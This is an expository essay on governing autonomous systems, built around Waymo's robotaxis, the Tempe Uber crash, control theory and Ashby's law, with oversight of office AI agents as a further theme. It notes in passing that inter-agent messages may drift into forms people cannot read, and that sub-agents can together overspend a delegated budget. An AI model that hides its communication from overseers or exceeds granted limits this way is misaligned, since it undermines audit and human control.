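# Why governing ecosystems of autonomous systems takes several capabilities at once

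## Autonomous systems and what surrounds them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Robotaxis are probably the best-known kind. Other examples are trading programs and AI agents, the software assistants that write code, process documents or answer customers on a company's behalf. All of these work among people, companies, public authorities and other machines, and many of their failures arise from interactions between these parties rather than inside any one of them. The ideas for governing such arrangements are older than the machines and come from British coal mines, American missile programmes and control engineering.

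### A robotaxi service and its parts

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the fleet had 3,000 vehicles and gave over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

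Waymo's driverless cars depend on people as well as software. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any moment, or one for every 43 cars. Half are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The assistants do not steer the cars. When the driving software encounters a confusing situation, they can approve a course of action or clarify what the car is looking at (Senator Markey's office, 2026, in a report on seven autonomous vehicle companies). Only one American team, which also handles collisions and the police, could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

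The robotaxis' surroundings also include people who never signed up for the service, such as other drivers, pedestrians, bus passengers and fire crews who need a clear lane. They include the city's traffic signals and several authorities too. Waymo needed a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission before it could charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco (Waymo, 2023). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict where the cars drive, and in November 2026 it ordered them off the freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. The city's transport agency kept robotaxis away from the northern waterfront during Fleet Week, a naval festival. But Mayor Daniel Lurie had to go to state officials when he wanted tighter rules for the cars in general, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks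 down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology whose joint behaviour produces the outcome. Waymo is one, with its cars, remote staff and operating procedures, and so is the fire department, with its engines, dispatchers and protocols. An ecosystem consists of several autonomous and sociotechnical systems that have different owners and affect one another. Stahl (2021), in *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing*, points out that an ecosystem's boundary depends in part on who is looking and what they want to achieve. For example, an analyst who draws the boundary around the cars will leave out the buses delayed behind them.

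A controller is any person, program or institution that acts on a process to keep it within limits. The driving software controls the car, Waymo's managers control the fleet, and the DMV has some control over Waymo. Each works through a control loop, a cycle of observing the process, deciding, acting and observing the result. The software completes this loop many times a second, while the DMV's loop runs through incident reports, meetings and formal orders and can take months.

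Controllers try to prevent hazards, which are states of the system that lead to harm if outside conditions are bad enough. A robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. It does little harm on an empty street at four in the morning, but if a fire engine is behind it, somebody may die. The definition is useful because a company or a regulator can do something about cars stopped in lanes, even though nobody can control when fires happen.

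An overseer needs governance capabilities, such as the ability to set limits, observe, understand and intervene. In San Francisco, these capabilities are divided. The DMV can limit where Waymo's cars go, but Waymo holds the detailed record of what each car did, and one of its teams can move a stopped car remotely.

### Where the ideas came from

The word "socio-technical" came from research on coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for applied social research, was looking for working practices that would raise productivity without much new capital. Britain's newly nationalised coal industry badly needed them because output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the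 Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and returned with news of the Haighmoor seam.

The men there worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, with one man assigned to each and supervisors coordinating them from outside. Trist found high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents in the Haighmoor, and much worse conditions in the rest of the mine. He concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise their work. He proposed treating people and equipment as one system whose results depend on how well the two fit together.

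This is rather weak evidence about productivity. It is a participant's account comparing one seam with the rest of the same pit, and better roof control had made a different mining technique possible in that seam, so the organisation of the groups may not explain the whole difference. But one good counterexample is enough to show that technology leaves room for choice, and the Haighmoor was one. In *Socio-technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues applied the idea to pits in Durham at different levels of mechanisation, while a parallel project applied it to the Indian textile industry.

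Fred Emery, who worked with Trist, connected the mining studies to open systems theory, which the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had developed to describe how an organism stays stable while exchanging material with its surroundings. Emery argued that an enterprise does something similar, and that its machinery partly determines how. Trist later distinguished three scales of sociotechnical study: the work group, the whole organisation, and society.

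Systems theory grew out of Bertalanffy's work and cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener brought it into engineering. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) traces both roots to the 1930s and 1940s, when engineers had begun to build things too complicated to understand piece by piece. The control loop comes from this tradition. In its standard form, a sensor measures the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator changes the process to bring it closer to the target. The controller also needs some model of how the process will respond. Every stage takes time. The actuator reacts late, the process reacts later still, and the sensor may take readings only at intervals. These delays limit how quickly and how fully a controller can correct a disturbance, especially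 when the process is fast.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, extended the loop from machines to people and institutions. His group at the Risø laboratory began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. When the researchers compared their designs with accident records, they found that they also had to study operators and their displays, then managers, and eventually lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranges all of them in levels, with the hazardous process at the bottom, followed by the staff, the management, the company, the regulators and associations, and finally government. Laws, company policies and work plans pass down through the levels, while logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up. Such an arrangement of controllers, linked by orders and returning information, is called a control structure.

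Two of Rasmussen's observations bear directly on autonomous systems. First, the rungs change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, management structures more slowly, and legislation slowest. Second, people on each rung see only their own part. He illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium. In Leveson's retelling, the loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the ship's upper car deck at high spring tide, so crews routinely filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the timetable, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before departure instead of staying to check that the bow doors had closed. The captain left the mooring believing that they had. Several people in separate departments had each made an economical decision that looked sensible to them, and none of them could see how the decisions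 combined.

Rasmussen drew a single ladder, with one company and one hazardous process on it. A city with robotaxis has several ladders, and the robotaxi company and the bus operator do not report to each other. His scheme is still useful there, but it does not cover how controllers on neighbouring ladders should deal with one another.

In the 1950s, American aerospace engineers applied ordinary safety engineering to ballistic missiles and military aircraft, and did not notice problems at the interfaces between parts until they had lost the hardware. Investigators traced a large share of these accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. The discipline that emerged, System Safety, aims to build safety into the whole system from the start. Leveson, who spent three decades in the field, combined it with Rasmussen's work and control theory in an accident model called STAMP,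 which explains accidents as inadequate control of a system. The hazard analysis method STPA is based on this model.

### Why a safe part does not make a safe whole

Much of Leveson's argument depends on distinguishing reliability from safety, terms that people often use interchangeably. Reliability is the probability that something will meet its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows.

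As the lander descended towards Mars, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. Engineers knew that the legs did this, and it was not a defect. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as specified, and shut down the descent engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and software had each met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Better legs or software that followed its specification more dependably would not have saved the mission.

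Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but it makes no sense to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it will go into and what it will be connected to. Similarly, a landing procedure may be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another.

Reliability also depends on circumstances, since its definition mentions "given conditions", and a valve that works at room temperature may jam in extreme heat. Leveson concedes this in a footnote. But the conditions for reliability can be written into a specification and reproduced by a tester without the rest of the plant, whereas the conditions for safety include the behaviour of everything else nearby. Reliability still matters, because parts break and broken parts cause accidents, but certifying each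 part does not show that the parts are safe together.

A robotaxi that stops when it cannot make sense of the road may be doing what its designers intended, and for one car on a quiet street this is a sensible fallback. But during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, stationary robotaxis blocked city streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The DMV also took context into account in its freeway order, which followed encounters with emergency vehicles and construction sites on highways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The order still allowed the cars to drive in city traffic. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles injured nobody. That is reassuring about collisions, but injury counts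 don't include disruptions such as a blocked bus.

Safety and reliability can conflict. When Waymo took its cars off the road ahead of the November 2026 storms, it made its taxi service less reliable but presumably safer.

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American research workshops, conclude that a case for trusting an autonomous system holds only in the context it was made for. Autonomous systems tend to work in places without clear boundaries, where conditions shift and some of the other parties may be hostile. Anyone who approves such a system therefore needs to revisit the case when the context changes, even if the software stays the same.

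### What changes with AI agents

The AI agents now entering offices consist of a large language model and surrounding software that lets the model act. The agent plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. This is a control loop, like the one in a self-driving car, but language-model agents are more general. The same model can handle an insurance claim and edit a company's code.

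Human institutions have long experience of coordinating imperfect actors, and some of their practices for governing employees also work well for autonomous systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, lists several. An organisation can give each agent only the permissions its job requires, prevent whoever starts a consequential action from also approving it, keep audit trails, and check its suppliers. Problems arise where these practices depend on the actor being a person.

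Speed is the clearest example. A clerk who misreads an instruction makes a few mistakes before a colleague notices. Agents act at machine speed, so an error can pass through a chain of them before anyone opens the first alert. Procedures for referring doubtful cases to a supervisor depend on cases arriving at a human pace. When they arrive faster, the supervisor falls behind. This is the old problem of delay in the control loop, made worse because the process has become much faster without any change in the human controller's speed.

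A company can run many instances of an agent from one specification, and a flaw in the specification is present in all of them. Human employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, and organisations rely on this more than they realise when they ask one person to check another's work. A second instance of the same agent is a weaker check because it may well miss the same errors. Robotaxi fleets have the same weakness. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of its cars after some of them drove into flooded roads.

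An agent instance may exist only for the length of one task, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit cannot deter it. Reid and colleagues conclude that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does. This is harder to arrange when agents can start other agents, each of which needs its own suitably narrow authority. Messages between agents may also drift into forms that people cannot read, which would weaken the audit trail.

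Finally, what an overseer can do depends heavily on whether agents work across company boundaries. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation runs every agent, it can impose any rules it likes on all of them. When several organisations share a platform or a contract, each governs its own agents under common rules and has a limited view of the others' agents. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and an agent has to treat strangers' agents as untrusted. City traffic resembles the shared platform because the vehicles have many owners but are mostly subject to one set of traffic laws.

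As of mid-2026, commercial agents were appearing in most industry sectors, according to the same study, which drew on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Companies mainly used agents internally for work that a person or an automatic test could check afterwards, such as programming and research, or put narrowly restricted agents in front of customers to process documents or answer queries. Deliberate coordination among agents was rare. Coding tools did start helper agents to work in parallel, but the researchers had not yet seen an organisation purposely connect different agents across several business functions. Because the study relied on conversations with selected firms, it is better evidence of how agents were being used than of how widely.

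Private users face fewer obstacles. They can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that pursues open-ended requests with considerable freedom, without approval from a compliance department. Such agents have started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. A firm's systems may therefore already be dealing with customers' agents, even if the firm never decided to allow it.

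## Why the capabilities are needed together

Each governance capability depends on the others, so a regulator or company cannot rely on becoming very good at just one. A regulator that collects more data about every vehicle gains little if it cannot act on that data. Similarly, a company that installs a faster way of switching off AI agents still needs to know when to use it. Control theory makes this intuition more precise and helps to show where it stops being true.

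### The conditions of control

Leveson, following the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, lists four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process for estimating what its actions will do, and a way to find out what state the process is in, which engineers call observability.

A thermostat meets these conditions in a simple way. The goal is the number on the dial, the heater changes the room, and the thermometer measures it. The model is the assumption, built into the wiring, that heating warms the room. If the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees, a more powerful heater only overheats the room faster.

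A controller's model of the situation is easy to forget because people notice it only when it is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's engines responded correctly to the command that doomed the spacecraft, and the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had no trouble leaving the mooring. In both cases the controls worked, but the controller's model was wrong.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, draw on experience in the Nordic nuclear industry and arrive at nearly the same list. They require a system model, observability, controllability and a preference relation, which is a way of telling desired outcomes from undesired ones. Two of these are slightly more demanding than Leveson's versions. Controllability requires that the available actions can move the system to the state the controller wants. A driver on ice can press the brake pedal but has little control over where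 the car goes. A preference relation can also rank outcomes that serve different aims. Wahlström and Rollenhagen point out that safety is never the only consideration in a control loop, so somebody has to decide how to weigh it against output or cost.

They describe their conditions as necessary for successful control, but do not claim that anyone can list conditions sufficient for the safety of a whole system. There may always be some sequence of events that nobody has thought of. A controller that lacks one of the conditions has lost control, but luck may still prevent harm for years, just as people in a house with a broken thermostat do not freeze if the weather stays mild.

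*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It names four aspects of control, which do not match Leveson's four conditions one for one. Sensing, decision-making and intervention form one aspect, the control loop, and the model is part of decision-making. The other three aspects are being able to set goals and change them when circumstances change, having enough capacity to deal with the disturbances the controller meets, and, where a system contains other systems, having goals compatible enough that the systems do not work against each other.

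These lists explain most of what an overseer of autonomous systems has to be able to do. Setting limits expresses the goal, observing supplies the state, understanding supplies the model, and intervening is the action. Leveson's four conditions cover a single controller whose goal and model are still right. Overseers also need to coordinate when there are several controllers, and to learn because goals and models go out of date.

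Chin and colleagues also describe how the aspects affect one another. A delivery company can give its drivers a lot of discretion, which helps them get round a closed road but also lets them pursue aims of their own. Strict rules keep the drivers in line but make them worse at handling surprises. The company usually can't maximize both compliance and adaptability, and it needs a working control loop to detect when the balance is wrong. In another of their examples, someone oversees an assembly process too complicated for one person to follow. Because the overseer lacks the capacity to understand the process, they cannot decide what to do and so do not intervene.

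The same accident can also look like a different failure depending on where the investigator starts. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a launch on a cold morning, when a rubber seal called an O-ring let hot gas escape. An engineer may see a seal unsuited to the cold. But NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the goal of launching often conflicted with safety. Leveson adds a failure of information. Engineers had long known that the second O-ring was not a real backup, but this never entered the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and those who made the launch decision did not know it. A better seal would have fixed that morning's problem without changing the schedule or the database.

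Chin and colleagues use cases like this to illustrate their categories rather than to test them. Since the categories overlap, an accident that fits none of them would be hard to find. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting which systems will fail.

### Ashby's law

Ashby (1956) used the law of requisite variety to explain how much ability to act is enough in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. "Variety" here means the number of different states or options something has.

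Control can be described with a table that has a row for every kind of disturbance and a column for every response available to the controller. Each cell contains the outcome of that response to that disturbance. The disturbance that occurs determines the row, and the controller then chooses the column. A good controller keeps the outcomes within a small set, ideally just the desired one.

Ashby's basic version assumes that all the entries in a column differ, so one response cannot turn two different disturbances into the same outcome. The controller can therefore bring about any given outcome for at most as many disturbances as it has responses. With *r* rows (disturbances) and *c* columns (responses), it has to accept at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, as *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the relevant chapter, explains.

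If robotaxis get stuck in 12 different ways and a remote assistant has only three responses (telling the car to wait, go round the obstacle or pull over), there will be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however clever the assistant is. If only one outcome is acceptable, the assistant can reach it for at most three kinds of trouble, and the rest will end some other way. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's summary of this law, "only variety can destroy variety". The law is often written with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances are about 3.58 bits of variety and three responses are about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

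The assumption about columns is strong, because a single response often deals with several disturbances. Braking, for example, stops a car whether the thing ahead is a cyclist, a dog or a fallen branch. If each response can turn up to four disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum falls to 12/(3 × 4) = 1, and three responses may be enough. This is why engineers like general fallbacks such as "stop". But whether a fallback produces the same outcome each time depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If a log records only collisions, stopping in front of a fire engine has the same recorded outcome as any other stop.

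The law also sets only a lower limit on the number of outcomes. To reach it, the controller has to pick the right column every time, so it must be able to tell the rows apart. Suppose the assistant's screen shows just two kinds of trouble, "blocked" and "confused". An assistant who always answers the same screen with the same instruction will use at most two of the three responses, so the minimum rises from 4 outcomes to 12/2 = 6. With no screen, the assistant has to give every car the same instruction, and all 12 outcomes remain possible however many instructions are available.

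*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. An agent needs enough different actions and enough different internal states to represent the situations it may face, and the smaller of the two limits what it can handle. More tools do not help an agent that cannot tell when to use them, nor does a richer memory help one that has no suitable action to take. This is a position paper that applies an old theorem to a new kind of machine, and the "variety" of an office or a city is hard to count. But the argument seems broadly right that a surplus of one capability in a control loop cannot make up for a lack of another.

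### The arithmetic of one loop

Suppose that a control loop depends on four capabilities, that each is adequate on 90% of the occasions when someone needs it, and that they fail independently. All four are adequate on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 of occasions, or about 66%, so the loop fails about one time in three. An overseer who looks at each capability separately would miss this, because each score looks respectable.

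Suppose the overseer spends the whole budget on one capability and makes it perfect. The loop improves only to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Raising all four from 90% to 95% would improve it more, to 81%. If any one capability falls to zero, so does the loop, however good the others are.

The 90% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence leaves out several things, including that failures may overlap. The loop works 90% of the time if the four capabilities always fail together, but only 60% of the time if no two ever fail together. Overlapping failures are better for a single loop because one missing capability is enough to break it. They are worse for backup safeguards, which help only if they do not all fail at once.

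Averages also hide what happens on the days that matter most. If each capability is adequate 95% of the time on ordinary days, but only 45% of the time on the one day in ten with a storm or a power cut, each still averages 90%. The loop as a whole then works 74% of the time, which looks like an improvement on 66%, but it works only 4% of the time on the difficult days.

Finally, capabilities can compensate for one another or weaken one another. A car that drives slowly can manage with a poorer forecast of what pedestrians will do, because it has more time to correct a mistake. But a car that often mistakes harmless objects for dangers may brake so erratically that its engineers restrict the brakes, and its poor understanding then also limits its ability to act. Something similar happened in Arizona in 2018.

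### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and lit by street lights.

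The car had radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera (KPBS, 2019). It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in that time, several times the distance it needs to stop.

The software could not use this early detection, even though the sensor data was good. According to Smart Cities Dive, it could not represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of what it had detected, using labels that included "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, an account of the last seconds before the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it lost the record of her movement and did not predict that she was heading into the car's path.

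According to the same account, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. Moments later it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. With 1.2 seconds left, the situation was an emergency and the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour.

Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking while its own computer was driving. Uber said that Volvo's system was designed for a human driver and was not compatible with its own, according to Streetsblog USA. The car could still slow down gradually, and it alerted the operator to the slowdown about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

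Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do in practice. The distinction applies to these brakes, since the car was physically able to brake hard. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is plausible for hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour. With 1.2 seconds left, the car had about 21 metres. Full braking at that point would probably not have prevented the collision, especially as brakes take a moment to respond, but it would have made the collision much slower.

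The remaining safeguard was the operator, who could brake or steer at any time. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each test vehicle from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two.

The car detected Herzberg but could not brake hard for her, so that depended on the operator, who was not looking. The car's alert came a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for a person to do anything useful.

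The loops further up also had gaps. Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, so nobody was specifically responsible for asking whether one operator was enough for a car with restricted brakes. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. It later recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, require anyone testing such systems to submit a safety self-assessment explaining how they intend to test safely, as NHTSA's reply (2020) records. Without even these assessments, a regulator has very little from which to build a model of what it is supposed to oversee.

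The crash partly supports the claim that the capabilities are needed together. Five seconds of sensor data did not make up for a missing concept of jaywalking, and a working brake pedal did not help when the operator was not looking. But saving Herzberg did not necessarily require closing every gap. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim, though the distances make it plausible, and if it is right, the car would not have needed emergency braking. An attentive operator might also have been enough. Each control loop needs all of its parts, but one complete loop can prevent an accident even when others are broken, and this crash happened because no loop was complete.

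One crash also can't show how often incomplete loops operate without an accident. Test cars with distracted operators presumably drove many miles without hitting anyone, but accident investigators didn't report on those miles.

### Designing the hazard out

A sceptic may reply that overseers should remove hazards at the source so that they don't need all this control. Wahlström and Rollenhagen list elimination among the ways of dealing with a threat, along with isolating it, controlling it and limiting the damage. A company that tests its cars on a closed track does not need to predict what jaywalkers will do. In Tempe, Herzberg crossed about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, at a spot that pedestrians had used before. A crossing there might have protected people from human drivers as well as self-driving cars.

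This is a good objection, and where disturbances are easy to eliminate, eliminating them is usually the better choice. Doing so removes rows from Ashby's table. If the city and the company can reduce 12 kinds of disturbance to 3, three responses can be enough.

However, removing one hazard may create another or make the system worse in some other way. Leveson gives the example of replacing a material to reduce the risk of fire, which may also reduce reliability or efficiency. Similarly, when Uber disabled its car's emergency manoeuvres, it removed the danger of unnecessary hard braking in traffic, but also the car's ability to brake hard for a person.

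People may also change their behaviour in response to a safer design. Leveson reports that Rasmussen saw this repeatedly in nuclear power, where improvements based on a model of one local feature led people to adapt in ways that cancelled the benefit. So although eliminating hazards reduces the control an overseer needs in daily operation, sometimes by a lot, the designer still needs to know what the hazards are, choose which ones to remove and check later that they have stayed removed. This is also a control loop, but it runs during design and maintenance rather than during every journey.

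### Leaving it to liability

Another possibility is to make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Public authorities would then need only courts. A company knows its own system far better than a regulator does, and it can change the software overnight. If a death costs it enough money, it has a reason to watch its operators, improve its models and repair its brakes.

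Liability supplies a motive, which is one part of a goal, but it does not supply the other conditions. Uber could expect legal trouble if one of its test cars killed somebody, and it still sent the cars out with one operator each and no formal safety plan. A larger expected penalty might have changed that decision. But a company can also misjudge a risk it very much wants to avoid, and engineers do not learn from a higher penalty that their software fails to account for jaywalkers.

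A court is also a slow controller. It has to find out what happened, determine whose conduct caused it and impose a remedy that changes behaviour. The evidence for the first two tasks comes largely from the company's own records. Those tasks were comparatively easy in Tempe, where there was one car, one company and one victim. Establishing who caused a delay involving two robotaxi fleets, a faulty traffic signal and a bus would be much harder, and each bus passenger would have lost too little to sue. If the harm is large enough, the company may be unable to pay for it.

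Timing is another difficulty. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that when harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up. If the damage doubles every week, waiting four weeks makes it 16 times as large. A remedy that comes after the damage, such as a lawsuit, works badly in such a case, although the paper is not about lawsuits in particular.

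Liability therefore works best where harm is visible, has a clear cause and falls on someone with a reason to sue a solvent company, as in many collisions. Liability is useful as part of an oversight arrangement, but it is a poor substitute for the whole arrangement where those conditions do not hold.

### Whether "control" is the right idea

A deeper objection is that all of this treats society like a heating system. Unlike the rooms a thermostat controls, companies read regulations and look for loopholes.

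Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI governance wrongly assumes that systems are stable and respond predictably to rules. Many laws sort AI systems into risk categories and attach duties to each. Companies can respond by splitting a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, moving the work to another country, or passing the risk on to their customers. Compliance then rises on paper while the harm occurs elsewhere. Paz thinks better risk scores will not solve this, because the risk comes from interactions and is not a fixed property of any product. He proposes treating regulation as an intervention in a changing system rather than as control, with regulators observing the effects and revising the rules.

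The mechanism is plausible. When the DMV orders robotaxis off the freeways, some of their trips may move to city streets. Whether the public is safer overall depends on what the cars do there, which a count of freeway incidents would not measure. But Paz argues mainly from the general properties of complex systems. He gives good reasons to expect that harm will sometimes move, and much less evidence about how often it moves or how much of it does.

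Kolt and colleagues make a related case but focus more on what regulators should do. In their example, algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay, and those prices feed into the next predictions. A model that doesn't account for this feedback will become inaccurate even if it was accurate at the start. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as new information arrives, and sometimes act on incomplete evidence. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures help most at the beginning, when officials know least.

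That last recommendation is consistent with the claim that an overseer needs a model before acting. The model only has to be adequate for the decision, and a quick, reversible decision can rest on a cruder model than a permanent one. For example, an official who knows only that an infection spreads quickly between people has a model good enough to justify closing a border for a while, but not to design a vaccine.

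The critics' proposals look a lot like control loops. Paz wants regulators to map the system, simulate how people might respond to a rule, observe the results and steer away from harmful patterns. This proposal has the parts of a control loop, namely a model, observation, action and a goal. Chin and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and should seek "attunement" with it instead of control. The methods recommended for attunement, such as watching how the system operates and shaping its conditions, are close to the constraints and incentives a delivery company uses to direct its drivers. Much of the disagreement is about the word "control" and how much certainty it implies.

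The objection also exposes a limit of Ashby's table. The table has a fixed set of rows, but in a city or a market some disturbances are responses to the controller. A regulator with a good answer to each of 12 known problems may face a thirteenth that those answers created. The minimum of *r*/*c* is still correct for any given table, but a regulator can't calculate it once and then rely on it. The overseer has to model how people will react to its actions and keep checking whether they reacted that way.

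## Setting limits and granting authority

Most limits on autonomous systems begin as undisputed aims, such as keeping road workers alive. A car cannot apply that aim and an inspector cannot check it, so somebody has to turn it into a rule about things the car or inspector can detect. The rule usually ends up a little too strict in some places and too loose in others.

### From a harm to a rule

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. In the DMV's freeway order of November 2026, for example, the harm is the death or injury of a road worker, and the hazard is a driverless car inside a closed work zone with people in it. The safety constraint is therefore that the cars must stay out of active work zones.

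At first the cars had to apply this constraint themselves by recognising work zones, and they sometimes failed. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had missed ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had paused its freeway rides in May, and it resumed them later in the year. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

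On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from California freeways. The ban is much broader than a rule against driving through roadworks, since many freeway trips presumably pass none. But it is easier to apply reliably, because a map shows which roads are freeways, whereas the cars had just failed to recognise work zones. A controller that cannot rely on the distinction that matters can use a simpler one and accept losing some harmless trips.

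The rule also leaves part of the hazard in place, because the cars still drive on city streets, which have roadworks too. Limiting the rule to freeways is still defensible because collisions at higher speeds are more severe, as one of Waymo's engineering directors pointed out when the freeway service began (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo responded to the order by saying that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. That is relevant to how often the hazard leads to harm, but a regulator that restricts hazards can act before anyone is hurt.

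The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Someone must decide how much evidence is enough. A fleet that enters one in every 100 work zones it encounters, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 successes cannot confidently rule out a failure rate just below 1%.

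### What a limit can restrict

The freeway order limits a system's operating conditions, meaning where, when and in what circumstances it may run. The DMV also sets limits by stage, requiring a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

AI agents in offices more often work under permissions, spending caps and approval requirements. Permissions determine which tools and records an agent may use. An approval requirement lets an agent prepare an action, such as signing a lease, but leaves the decision to a person.

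Each of these has gaps. An agent with permission to email customers may email them a thousand times, and an agent with a spending cap may waste the full amount. Approval can catch both mistakes, but only if the approver reads the request. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people may stop exercising independent judgment and just approve what the AI suggests.

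Limits also tend to loosen over time. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority creep" in financial firms. An agent starts out supporting human decisions, and its owners gradually relax the confirmation steps and raise the thresholds. Eventually it acts with a lot of authority under controls meant for a cautious pilot, although nobody decided that it should. A company can prevent this by requiring separate approval and a record for each change to a threshold.

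### Dividing a budget among agents

Delegation can break a limit even when every agent obeys its instructions. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend €10,000 on equipping an office. The agent starts three sub-agents, for furniture, computers and kitchen equipment, and gives each a limit of €4,000. If each sub-agent spends its full allowance, together they spend €12,000, even though none has exceeded its own limit.

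The common rule that nobody may delegate authority they do not have does not limit total spending. If an agent authorized to spend €10,000 grants €4,000 to each of several other agents, each grant looks legitimate because it is below €10,000, but each one increases the total that can be spent. The rule works better for permission to read a file, because a file, unlike money, is not used up.

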